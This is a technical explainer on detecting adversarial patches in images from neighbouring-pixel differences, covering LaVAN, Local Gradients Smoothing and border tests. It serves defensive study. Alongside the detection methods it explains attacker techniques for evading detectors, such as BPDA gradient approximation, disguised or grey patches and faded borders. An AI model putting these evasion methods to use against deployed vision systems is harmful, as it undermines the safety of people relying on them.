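# Detecting adversarial patches from differences between neighbouring pixels

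## What adversarial patches are and why their pixels can give them away

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that a vision model gives a wrong output. The model may be a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, or an object detector, which locates and names the objects in it. The patch can be plainly visible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana and photographed the scene. The classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence when the sticker was absent and "toaster" with 99% confidence when it was present.

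Many of these patches look like coloured static. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but often not in such a patch, so a defender can search an image for regions where neighbours differ unusually. The defender needs neither the model nor an example of the attack. The search can fail, however, because the noisy look is a by-product of certain attack methods and attackers do not have to keep it.

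### The patch formula

An attacker applies a patch by replacing pixels:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, an array of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mask $m$ is an array of the same size that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The array $\delta$ holds the patch's own pixel values, $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, and $x'$ is the image that the model receives. The patch completely replaces the part of the clean image it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) uses this formula, although one line of its text has a minus sign before the last term where its algorithm has a plus. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) has the same formula with the mask written $p$.

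Most earlier work on adversarial images added faint noise to the whole picture, $x' = x + \delta$, with a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much any pixel could change. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested several defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* at a limit of 0.031, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. At that limit, the difference between two neighbouring pixels can change by at most 16 levels, 8 from each pixel. Pixels inside a patch have no such limit, so one can be black and the next white. Pixel differences are therefore a plausible signal for patches but a poor one for faint noise.

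An attack can also combine the two designs. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes attacks of the form $x + (N \odot M)$, where $M$ is again a mask but the noise $N$ is added to the photograph instead of replacing it. The attack changes only the masked area, but the original pixels still contribute to the values there.

### Adversarial Patch and LaVAN

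Researchers tested the first patch detectors on two attacks that appeared in December 2017 and January 2018. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on a later defence, notes that both are white-box attacks, which means the attacker has access to the model's internals.

The patch of Brown and colleagues is universal, meaning that one patch works on any image, and it is meant for printing. They looked for the patch $\hat{p}$ that maximises

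$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, and $A$ is an operation that applies a transformation $t$ (a rotation or a change of scale) to the patch $p$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. The expectation over transformations comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. At every step of the optimisation the attacker draws random transformations, applies them, and computes how the pixels should change to raise the target label's probability under those draws. Over many steps this yields a pattern that works on average across the whole range of transformations, and so has a chance of surviving a printer, a camera and an odd angle.

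By the usual estimate, the patch must cover about 10% of the image for this attack to succeed about 90% of the time. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, re-implemented the attack on 400 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. With a toaster patch covering 10% of the image and a required confidence of 90%, the attack succeeded 91%, 88% and 80% of the time on three classifiers. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less well.

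LaVAN, short for Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise, is smaller and purely digital. Karmon and colleagues placed a 42 by 42 pixel square near a corner of a 299 by 299 image, covering about 2% of its area and avoiding the main object. Each optimisation step raises the model's score for the target label and lowers the score of the label that currently scores highest. In the basic version, the patch is made for one image and one position. It reached the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of the configurations they tried, but shifting it by a single pixel brought the original label back.

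Karmon and colleagues got that 79% while letting pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, and no ordinary image file can store such values. They also made patches that stay within the range and work across images and positions. On 100 unseen images, these patches made the target label the top answer in 74.1% of attempts and reached 90% confidence in only 28.3%.

LaVAN is still a strong attack on an undefended model. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) ran it against the classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00% with a patch covering 2% of the image, and to 0.78% with one covering 4%.

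Attackers have since developed other methods. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that include patches against traffic-sign and person detectors, as well as adversarial clothing, stickers and projected light. Good results on Adversarial Patch and LaVAN do not necessarily carry over to all of these attacks.

### Why photographs are smooth and many patches are not

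Surfaces in a photograph tend to cover many pixels, so two adjacent pixels usually show the same wall or the same patch of sky. In *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, Huang and Mumford (1999) measured how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, using about 4,000 photographs of 1024 by 1536 pixels. They used the logarithm of intensity, so a difference between two pixels represents a ratio of light. Single pixels had a standard deviation of 0.79 around their image's average, while the difference between horizontal neighbours had a standard deviation of only 0.260, or roughly 25% more or less light.

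If neighbours were independent, the standard deviation of their difference would be $\sqrt{2} \times 0.79 \approx 1.12$, more than four times what Huang and Mumford found. One can also turn their two numbers into a correlation. For two pixels with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which here gives $\rho \approx 0.95$. A worked example by Barthelmé on one photograph agrees: a correlation of 0.98 between direct neighbours, and of 0.93 to 0.96 at a distance of four pixels. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, likewise describe a strong correlation that falls with distance. (The value 0.260 is no use as a ready-made threshold, since it refers to the logarithm of calibrated light measurements and ordinary image files store something else.)

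Huang and Mumford's histogram of differences between neighbouring pixels has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. A density proportional to $\exp(-|D/s|^{0.55})$ fits it well, where $D$ is the difference and $s$ a scale; a bell curve would have an exponent of 2. Most neighbours are nearly equal, but a small share, such as those on either side of an object's outline, differ greatly, so a single large difference is weak evidence of an attack. A compact area in which most neighbours differ strongly is much better evidence, which is why detectors average the differences over windows.

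To make a patch, the attacker computes how the model's output changes with each pixel of $\delta$, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, and repeats this up to thousands of times. The objective rewards only the wrong answer and has no penalty for jumps between neighbouring pixels, so a bright pixel can end up next to a dark one. Sharma and colleagues give essentially this explanation, saying that strong attacks need large changes and that optimisation without constraints ends in irregular, random-looking patterns. Naseer and colleagues observed that both Adversarial Patch and LaVAN concentrate high-frequency noise, meaning values that change over very short distances, in one place. They based their defence, Local Gradients Smoothing, on that observation.

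The observation holds better for some patches than for others. When Karmon and colleagues optimised patches to work across many images and positions, some came out with recognisable fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target class. Optimising over random shifts rules out patterns that stop working when moved by one pixel, so it favours coarser structure. The most abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels are probably found in patches made for a single image and position.

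An attacker can also directly optimise a patch to look smoother or more innocent. Brown and colleagues added a constraint that keeps the patch within a set distance of a chosen starting picture. In another experiment they pulled the patch towards a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. Disguised patches need more area, however. Karmon and colleagues put the size of a disguised patch at about 35% of the image, compared with 10% for an undisguised one with similar success. Sharma and colleagues see a general trade-off between stealth and strength, though they also report an objection from Liu and colleagues, who used a generative network called PS-GAN to make patches that look more natural and still attack strongly. Certain attacks tend to produce abrupt pixels, but an attack can work without them, so a detector that finds no abrupt region has ruled out only a noisy patch.

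### Image gradient and loss gradient

The word "gradient" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up makes it unclear what a detector needs to run. The image gradient is the rate at which pixel values change across the image, and it can be computed from neighbouring pixels without a model. The loss gradient is the rate at which a model's error changes when a pixel changes, and computing it takes the model and a backward pass through its layers. On a blank white wall the image gradient is close to zero everywhere, while the loss gradient may be large at some of the same pixels. The title of *Local Gradients Smoothing* refers to image gradients, while that of *Obfuscated Gradients* refers to loss gradients.

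Hayes's defence, which later papers call digital watermarking because it treats the patch like a watermark to remove, belongs with the loss gradient. Strictly speaking it uses the gradient of the predicted label's score and not of the error, but it needs the same backward pass. Hayes assumed that a patch dominates the model's decision, so that the influential pixels cluster densely on it, whereas in a clean image they are more thinly spread. His procedure has these steps:

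1. Compute a saliency map, which gives each pixel's influence on the predicted label. Hayes used guided backpropagation, a variant of the backward pass that discards negative signals.
2. Keep the pixels whose influence exceeds a threshold, and fill small holes between them.
3. Drop every connected region whose area is below a second threshold.
4. Black out what remains and classify the image again.

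On the classifier VGG-19, this defence neutralised about 95% of targeted attacks with patches covering 2% of the image. It worked less well on larger patches. For the toaster patch at the 90% confidence setting, the share fell to 54% when the patch covered 10% of the image and to 9% when it covered 25%. The defence also made the classifier mislabel 12% of clean images. Naseer and colleagues later ran it on all 50,000 validation images with Inception v3 and found that accuracy on clean images fell by almost 23 percentage points. They explain that in a clean image the influential pixels lie on the main object, so the defence blacks out what the classifier should label.

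The assumption is also doubtful for attacked images. Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to undo a misclassification, and for some patches most of those pixels lay outside the patch. A detector based on the image gradient avoids both problems because it does not use information about what influences the model. For the same reason, it cannot tell a harmless noisy texture from a harmful one.

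### Unaware attackers, adaptive attackers and BPDA

How well a detector does depends on what the attacker knew when making the patch. An unaware attacker optimises the patch against the model and takes no account of the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and optimises against model and detector together. Hayes tested both settings. His adaptive attacker knew the method but had to estimate its thresholds, by analogy with the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. The difference was large: with the same 2% of pixels scattered over the whole image instead of packed into one square, the defence's success rate dropped from 98% to under 5%. (Scattering the pixels does step outside the confined region that Hayes had set out to defend.)

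An adaptive attacker normally needs a loss gradient through the entire system, including the detector, but the detector often blocks it. A threshold test returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", so a slight change to a pixel doesn't change the output unless it crosses the threshold. The derivative is therefore zero, or undefined at the threshold, and gives an ordinary optimiser no direction to follow. A defence can look strong in tests only because this gradient is missing.

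Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, is the standard way around the obstacle. In *Obfuscated Gradients*, Athalye and colleagues introduced it and used it against several published defences. Suppose the defence is a filter $g$ that processes the image before the classifier $f$, so that the whole system is $f(g(x))$. The attacker runs the real $g$ on the forward pass and, on the backward pass only, substitutes a similar function that has a usable derivative. If the filter changes the image little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is then approximately

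$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered version, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Using the substitute for the filter on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless in the cases Athalye and colleagues tried.

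The identity is still the usual choice, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which applies BPDA to filters whose exact gradient would take too much time and memory to compute. But the identity may be a poor fit for patch detectors. A defence that blacks out a flagged region drastically changes the pixels the attacker controls, so $g(x)$ is far from $x$ there, and a detector that only raises an alarm doesn't return an image at all. In both cases, a closer substitute would replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve that rises steeply around it. A test that uses only the identity may overstate how well the detector resists attack.

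## Computing the differences between neighbouring pixels

A detector of this kind first computes a difference map, an array of how much each pixel's value differs from its neighbours' values. Several formulas can produce this map. They give similar results on smooth surfaces, but one common formula returns zero on the finest noise.

### The formulas

Let $I(i,j)$ be the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, on a scale from 0 to 255. The forward differences subtract a pixel from the neighbour on its right and from the neighbour below it:

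$$D_x(i,j) = I(i,j+1) - I(i,j), \qquad D_y(i,j) = I(i+1,j) - I(i,j)$$

The central differences skip the pixel itself and compare the neighbours on either side:

$$C_x(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j+1) - I(i,j-1)}{2}, \qquad C_y(i,j) = \frac{I(i+1,j) - I(i-1,j)}{2}$$

Either pair can be combined into the gradient magnitude, which measures steepness regardless of direction. With forward differences it is

$$|\nabla I| = \sqrt{D_x^2 + D_y^2}$$

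Naseer and colleagues built Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) on this magnitude, after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 within each image.

The total variation of a region $R$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all neighbouring pairs inside it:

$$TV(R) = \sum_{R} |D_x| + \sum_{R} |D_y|$$

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sums the forward gradient magnitude instead, a version it takes from a penalty that patch designers use to keep patches smooth. The two versions produce different numbers, so a threshold chosen for one is wrong for the other.

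The second difference, or Laplacian, compares a pixel with all four neighbours at once:

$$L(i,j) = I(i,j+1) + I(i,j-1) + I(i+1,j) + I(i-1,j) - 4I(i,j)$$

The second difference is zero on a steady ramp because the changes on either side cancel. Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) uses the size of the second difference where LGS uses the gradient magnitude. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested both defences on models that estimate motion between video frames. ILP did less damage to clean images, but the paper attributes this to how ILP repairs the flagged areas, so the comparison doesn't show which operator gives the better map.

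### One grid, all the operators

The grid below has a smooth ramp in its first three columns, a sharp edge between columns 3 and 4, and noise in its bottom right corner.

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 20 & 30 & 130 & 130 & 130 \\ 10 & 20 & 30 & 130 & 130 & 130 \\ 10 & 20 & 30 & 130 & 130 & 130 \\ 10 & 20 & 30 & 200 & 40 & 170 \\ 10 & 20 & 30 & 60 & 220 & 30 \\ 10 & 20 & 30 & 190 & 50 & 210 \end{pmatrix}$$

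The table gives each quantity at one pixel of each kind. The last row is the total variation of the 3 by 3 block centred on that pixel.

| Quantity | Ramp (row 2, column 2) | Edge (row 2, column 3) | Noise (row 5, column 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward difference, horizontal | 10 | 100 | −190 |
| Forward difference, vertical | 0 | 0 | −170 |
| Central difference, horizontal | 10 | 55 | −15 |
| Central difference, vertical | 0 | 0 | 5 |
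| Gradient magnitude, forward | 10 | 100 | 255 |
| Gradient magnitude, central | 10 | 55 | 16 |
| Second difference | 0 | 90 | −700 |
| Total variation of the block | 60 | 330 | 1,880 |

A single forward difference is about twice as large for the noise as for the edge. Total variation is almost six times as large, because all 12 neighbouring pairs in the noisy block differ strongly, while only 3 of the 12 pairs in the edge block straddle the edge. The second difference separates the two even better at this pixel, where a bright value has four dark neighbours. However, it also responds on both sides of an edge, and at row 2, column 4 it is −100.

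Image files usually store pixel values as unsigned 8-bit integers, and subtracting in that format gives 30 − 220 = 66 instead of −190, so the program has to convert the values to a wider signed type first. Pixels in the last column have no neighbour on the right. Padding the image with zeros creates a false edge along the border, so it is safer to leave those differences out.

### What central differences miss

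The noisy pixel in the grid has a central gradient magnitude of 16, barely more than the ramp and far less than the edge. The row 0, 100, 0, 100 shows why. Its forward differences are 100, −100 and 100. Its central differences at the two middle pixels are (0 − 0)/2 and (100 − 100)/2, both zero, because pixels two steps apart are equal, so a map built from central differences would show this row as flat.

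The loss depends on how fine the pattern is. Forward differences turn a wave of amplitude 1 that repeats every $p$ pixels into a wave of amplitude $2\sin(\pi/p)$, and central differences turn it into one of amplitude $\sin(2\pi/p)$. These amplitudes are 0.77 and 0.71 at $p = 8$, and 1.41 and 1 at $p = 4$. At $p = 2$, the finest pattern an image can hold, they are 2 and 0, and this is the only period at which central differences lose the wave completely. The loss for random noise falls between those at $p = 4$ and $p = 2$. If the pixels are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, forward differences have a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$ and central differences have half that, $0.71\sigma$.

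Many programs use central differences implicitly. NumPy's `gradient` function computes them everywhere except at the ends of an array. The Sobel operator, a standard edge filter, adds central differences from three adjacent rows or columns with weights 1, 2 and 1, so it also returns zero on one-pixel stripes and checkerboards. In their method section, Naseer and colleagues write the gradient with partial derivatives and name no discrete operator, but *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) states that LGS uses Sobel. Two implementations of LGS that both appear faithful can therefore give different results on the noise they are meant to find. Forward differences are the safer choice for detecting pixel-level noise.

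### Grey values or colour channels

The formulas above take one number per pixel, but a colour image has three: red, green and blue. The simplest solution is to convert the image to grey first, commonly with

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Suppose one pixel is red, (200, 0, 0), and its neighbour is dark green, (0, 102, 0). Their grey values are 59.8 and 59.9, which both round to 60. The grey difference is therefore zero, although the red channel changes by 200 and the green channel by 102. A viewer could easily see a checkerboard of these two colours, but it would not appear in the difference map.

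Grey conversion also weakens ordinary colour noise. If the three channels vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the grey value has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{0.299^2 + 0.587^2 + 0.114^2} \approx 0.67\sigma$, so the detector loses about a third of the signal before it computes any differences.

The alternative is to compute differences in each channel and then merge them. For the red and green pair, the largest channel difference is 200, the sum is 302, and the square root of the summed squares is about 224. If all three channels change by the same amount $d$, as in grey noise, the three rules give $d$, $3d$ and $1.73d$. Taking the largest has the advantage that grey noise keeps the value it would have in a grey image. Whichever rule a detector uses, the threshold has to be set with that rule. (Scheurer and colleagues write both LGS and ILP as going from a three-channel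 image to a single map, but their formulas leave the merging rule open.)

Computing the differences separately for each colour channel helps less on JPEG files. JPEG separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution, as Naseer and colleagues describe. This averages away much of any alternation between red and green in neighbouring pixels, but it also makes such noise less useful to the attacker.

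A detector that relies on colour alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a grey patch. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) describes a filter that slides a 9 by 9 window over the image and blacks out the central pixel if the window contains at least 11 of 16 possible hues and has high average saturation. On scenes from a driving simulator, the filter changed about 5,900 patch pixels per attacked image and only about 8 pixels per clean test image. To get past it, an evaluation team built a grey patch, which has no saturation, with a white cross dividing it into four parts. With all the paper's filters switched on, mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, was 44.3% under the ordinary coloured patch and 38.0% under the grey one, compared with 19.3% for an undefended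 model under attack. The grey patch weakened the defence somewhat, so a colour test works better as a supplement to brightness differences than as a replacement.

### Rough texture and sharp borders

Neighbouring pixels can differ sharply inside a patch, along its border, or both. A plain grey square pasted onto a lawn has a sharp border but no texture, while a noisy patch with a faded rim has a lot of texture but hardly any border.

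LGS detects patches by their texture. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* proposes also using the patch's border, and one branch of its method predicts where the patch's edges lie. The paper objects that the Sobel step in LGS extracts every edge in the image and cannot single out the patch. That is true of the raw difference map, but LGS then averages the map over windows, which favours dense texture over isolated lines.

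Image forensics has studied borders for longer, to detect splicing, where a forger pastes part of one photograph into another. *Multi-Scale Cross-Fusion and Edge-Supervision Network for Image Splicing Localization* (2024) feeds Sobel edges to a neural network because traces may remain along the border even after the forger has tried to blend the pasted part in. *Fighting Fake News* (2018) points out that forgers often resize the pasted region, smooth its edges and compress the result again. An attacker could do the same to a digital patch, provided it still fools the model afterwards.

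### A worked border test

A test for patch borders can use a simple method from compression research. Video and image codecs process square blocks separately, which can leave visible seams between the blocks. *FPGA implementation of the procedures for video quality assessment* (2016) describes a measure that compares absolute differences between pixels across block borders with those between pixels right beside the borders. *New Approach of Estimating PSNR-B For De-blocked Images* (2013) does much the same with squared differences.

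For a patch, the test starts from a candidate rectangle. Along one side, let $B$ be the mean absolute difference between the last pixel outside and the first pixel inside. Let $A_{\text{out}}$ be the mean difference between the last two pixels outside, and $A_{\text{in}}$ the mean difference between the first two inside. A usable score is

$$S = \frac{B}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A_{\text{out}} + A_{\text{in}}) + 1}$$

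where the 1 prevents division by zero on flat surfaces. The table applies it to the left side of three candidates, each four pixels high. The slash marks the border.

| Candidate | Pixels in each row, outside / inside | $B$ | $A_{\text{out}}$ | $A_{\text{in}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth patch | 50 52 / 118 120; 51 52 / 121 120; 50 53 / 119 121; 52 51 / 120 118 | 67.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 24.5 |
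| Noisy patch | 50 52 / 200 40; 51 52 / 60 220; 50 53 / 190 50; 52 51 / 30 170 | 78.5 | 1.75 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Smooth patch with a faded rim | 52 75 / 97 120 in all four rows | 22 | 23 | 23 | 0.9 |

The smooth patch stands out clearly, though a texture detector would miss it. The noisy patch scores about 1 because the differences across its border are no bigger than those inside it. Comparing $B$ only with the differences outside the patch would raise the noisy patch's score to 28.5, but would also flag any place where a textured surface begins, such as the edge of a hedge against the sky. Fading the border over a few pixels defeats the test even for a smooth patch.

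One high-scoring side is weak evidence of a patch, since a door frame or a horizon also gives a long straight edge. A stricter test scores all four sides and keeps the lowest value. This test still requires finding the rectangle, whereas the codec measures use block positions that are already known. A 299 by 299 image contains 66,564 positions for a 42 by 42 square and about two billion upright rectangles of any size. If one in a million of those two billion rectangles matched falsely, each image would produce about 2,000 false matches. These counts also leave out patches photographed at an angle, which don't appear as upright rectangles.

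### Natural borders and the missing evaluation

Many harmless things, such as road signs, posters, screens, windows and book covers, have a closed, sharp border. *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) lists four natural causes of edges in an image: jumps in depth and changes in surface direction, material and lighting. A lit window in a dark wall can combine several of these. Even a foreign object stuck on a sign is weak evidence of an attack, since *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on road signs are common. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows existing patch defences wrongly removing shop windows and faces. Those defences don't rely on the border alone, but a shop window would be a hard case for a border test too.

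Depth can rule out some of these objects. Feng and colleagues first discard windows that contain an edge in a depth map, which spares the outlines of solid objects that stand in front of their background. They then black out a region with strong high-frequency content only if it fills at least 70% of its bounding rectangle. The depth check needs a depth sensor or an estimate of depth, however, and it does not spare a flat poster on a wall.

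A patch's outer border can also coincide with an edge already in the scene, where a strong difference between neighbouring pixels is not evidence of tampering. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) cut masks that follow the rim of a traffic sign and train the patch to match the sign's colour and texture.

There appears to be no published evaluation of a patch detector that uses only the border. The nearest result is for APEX, a system by Wang and colleagues that adds a texture map to a boundary map. To make the boundary map, they apply the Sobel operator at three image sizes, then take the second difference of the gradient's magnitude and direction. They tested the system with each map switched off in turn. Recall is the share of patches the system located, and the false-positive figure is based on images in which it flagged too much area outside the patch.

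| Patch type | Boundary map only: recall / false positives | Texture map only: recall / false positives | Both maps: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalistic | 61.9% / 1.3% | 93.7% / 24.0% | 82.4% / 5.6% |
| Naturalistic | 53.6% / 6.0% | 76.2% / 32.8% | 67.8% / 11.5% |
| Infrared | 60.1% / 12.6% | 68.2% / 35.9% | 66.4% / 19.5% |

With the boundary map alone, APEX missed more patches and raised far fewer false alarms. This result is not a good guide to how the rectangle test above would perform, because APEX searches only inside boxes where an object detector has found a possible person, which excludes most signs and windows, and it uses a separate segmentation model to outline the candidates. Its boundary map also responds to abrupt changes anywhere, including inside a noisy patch. The figures for the full system match those that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere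 for one attack of each type, so each row is probably based on a single attack.

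## Averaging differences over windows and flagging a region

A difference map has one value per pixel, but a detector has to flag regions. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), the 2018 defence by Naseer and colleagues, averages the map over small squares and compares each average with a fixed threshold. It then darkens the pixels in squares whose average exceeds the threshold and passes the repaired image to the classifier. A detector only needs to flag the squares, but the original tests measured flagging and repair together.

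### Rescaling the difference map

LGS first computes the gradient magnitude at every pixel and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, a step known as min-max normalisation:

$$g(i,j) = \frac{|\nabla I(i,j)| - \min|\nabla I|}{\max|\nabla I| - \min|\nabla I|}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the whole image, so the steepest pixel gets 1 and the flattest gets 0. Most photographs contain some equal neighbours, which makes the minimum zero or close to it. In practice $g$ is therefore the magnitude as a share of the largest magnitude in the image. (A completely uniform image makes the denominator zero, and a program has to catch that case.)

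A region's score therefore depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose a camera's sensor noise gives a gradient magnitude of about 3 brightness levels. This noise has $g = 0.15$ in a foggy scene whose steepest pixel has a magnitude of 20, but $g = 0.01$ in a sunlit street with a maximum of 300. With its threshold of 0.1, LGS would flag the noise throughout the foggy picture and nowhere in the street. A patch with an average magnitude of 30 scores 0.12 if the image's maximum is 250, but 0.083 if the maximum is 361, the highest value that forward differences can produce on a scale from 0 to 255.

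A patch can also lower scores elsewhere in the image. If the largest gradient magnitude in a clean image is 180 and the patch raises it to 340, all scores outside the patch fall by almost half. A hedge that scored 0.15 in the clean image now scores 0.08 and is no longer flagged. LGS may therefore flag more harmless regions in a clean image than in the same image with a patch.

### Averaging over windows

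Object outlines have high values of $g$, so darkening every pixel where $g$ is high would damage the objects to be classified. Naseer and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy on clean images, so they added windows to limit the damage. Each window is a square of 15 by 15 pixels that overlaps the next by 5, so a new window starts every 10 pixels. LGS averages the 225 values of $g$ in each window. It keeps the values if their mean is above 0.1 and otherwise sets them all to zero.

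A window therefore needs a sum above 22.5 to be suspicious. The table applies this threshold to several patterns on an otherwise flat background. "Full strength" means $g = 1$.

| Contents of the window | Sum of $g$ | Mean | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight full-strength edge, one pixel wide | 15 | 0.067 | No |
| Straight full-strength edge, two pixels wide | 30 | 0.133 | Yes |
| Even texture with $g = 0.12$ at every pixel | 27 | 0.120 | Yes |
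| Random noise in a 7 by 7 corner | 18 | 0.080 | No |
| Random noise in an 8 by 8 corner | 23 | 0.104 | Yes |
| Random noise throughout | 82 | 0.366 | Yes |

The noise rows assume independent pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 255. This noise has an average forward gradient magnitude of about 132, which is 0.366 of the largest possible value. Noise that fills a little over a quarter of a window is enough to flag it, and a window full of noise has an average more than three times the threshold.

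Edges come much closer to the threshold, and the choice of difference operator can determine whether a window is flagged. Forward differences register a sudden step from dark to bright in one column of pixels. Central differences and the Sobel operator respond equally on both sides of the step, which makes the edge two pixels wide. If that step is the steepest change in the image, a window containing it is flagged with Sobel but not with forward differences. Forward differences are safer here, as they are for fine noise, but some thin objects are still flagged. A bright cable one pixel wide against a dark sky has a jump on each side, so it fills two columns and LGS flags it.

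The mean also does not depend on how the steep pixels are arranged. Thirty full-strength pixels give the same score whether they form a line or a compact cluster, although only the cluster looks like a patch.

Naseer and colleagues used the same window size and threshold in all their experiments, on images of 299 by 299 pixels. These values may not suit images of other sizes.

### Combining windows into a region

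In a 299 by 299 image, the windows start at pixels 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 280, which gives 29 positions in each direction and 841 windows in total. The last windows end 4 pixels short of the right and bottom edges, so the published formulas leave these strips uncovered. An implementation can add a final window flush with each of these edges, which is worth doing because attackers often place patches near the border.

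Because the windows overlap, a pixel can belong to as many as four, only some of which may exceed the threshold. Naseer and colleagues write only that LGS puts the windows back together into a full map. One option is to keep a pixel's $g$ if any of its windows exceeded the threshold. This flags the largest area and is the easiest option to interpret for a detector. Another is to average the windows' results, which weakens the repair where they disagree. If a program writes one window over another, the result depends on the processing order.

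LGS has no rule for how many flagged windows indicate a patch, because it repairs each one regardless. A detector that raises an alarm needs such a rule. If one flagged window is enough, any of the 841 windows in an image can cause a false alarm. For patches of a known minimum size, the detector could instead require a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring flagged windows. Wherever a 42 by 42 pixel patch lies, it covers at least 169 of the 225 pixels in each of nine windows that form such a block. If the patch is as rough as random noise, all nine exceed the threshold. A straight edge two pixels wide can only flag windows in two neighbouring columns or rows, so it would not raise an alarm.

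This rule is inferred from the window layout and would need testing on photographs. It does not exclude gravel, foliage or dense print, which can fill many neighbouring windows, and it would miss patches too small to fill the block.

### Darkening the flagged pixels

The last step of LGS multiplies each pixel by a factor that shrinks as $g$ grows:

$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda g)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair, and LGS clips the product $\lambda g$ to the range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with value 200 and $g = 0.4$ becomes $200 \times (1 - 0.92) = 16$, and any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the same pixel of value 200 becomes 80. Pixels outside the flagged windows keep their values because LGS has already set their $g$ to zero.

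The method weakens a patch by removing most of its brightness, and much of the pattern disappears with it. Despite its name, it does not blur the patch, and it can even create differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, two neighbours of value 200 with $g$ of 0.4 and 0.1 become 16 and 154.

LGS applies $\lambda$ only after the threshold test, so changing $\lambda$ does not affect which windows it flags.

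### The original tests

The main test of LGS used the LaVAN attack against Inception v3. Naseer and colleagues made a patch for each of the 50,000 ImageNet images, using up to 1,000 optimisation steps, and placed it at a random position along the border. The patches were 42, 52 and 60 pixels on a side, or about 2%, 3% and 4% of the image. The attacker was unaware of the defence. The table gives the share of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly.

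| Patch | No defence | LGS, $\lambda = 2.3$ | LGS, $\lambda = 1.9$ | LGS, $\lambda = 1.5$ | Median filter, 3 by 3 | JPEG, quality 80 | JPEG, quality 30 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 71.05% | 71.84% | 72.72% | 70.59% | 74.35% | 70.04% | 60.25% |
| 42 pixels | 11.00% | 70.90% | 70.40% | 67.68% | 63.90% | 18.14% | 45.00% | 53.10% |
| 52 pixels | 2.79% | 69.84% | 68.84% | 64.13% | 62.15% | 6.23% | 33.72% | 48.73% |
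| 60 pixels | 0.78% | 69.37% | 66.98% | 55.67% | 59.81% | 2.06% | 22.04% | 43.59% |

With $\lambda = 2.3$, LGS restored most of the lost accuracy, and even with the largest patch, the defended classifier's accuracy was less than 2 percentage points below its accuracy on clean images. However, this setting lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.56 points. A weaker setting reduced that loss to 2.89 points but left the classifier much more vulnerable to the 60-pixel patch.

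The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both treat the whole image alike, whereas LGS can act strongly on a few windows and leave the rest alone. LGS at 2.3, the median filter and JPEG at quality 30 are the fairest settings to compare because they do similar damage to clean images. Against the 60-pixel patch, their accuracies were 69%, 60% and 22% respectively. Stronger JPEG compression helped against the patch, but at quality 10 it lowered accuracy on clean images by over 15 points.

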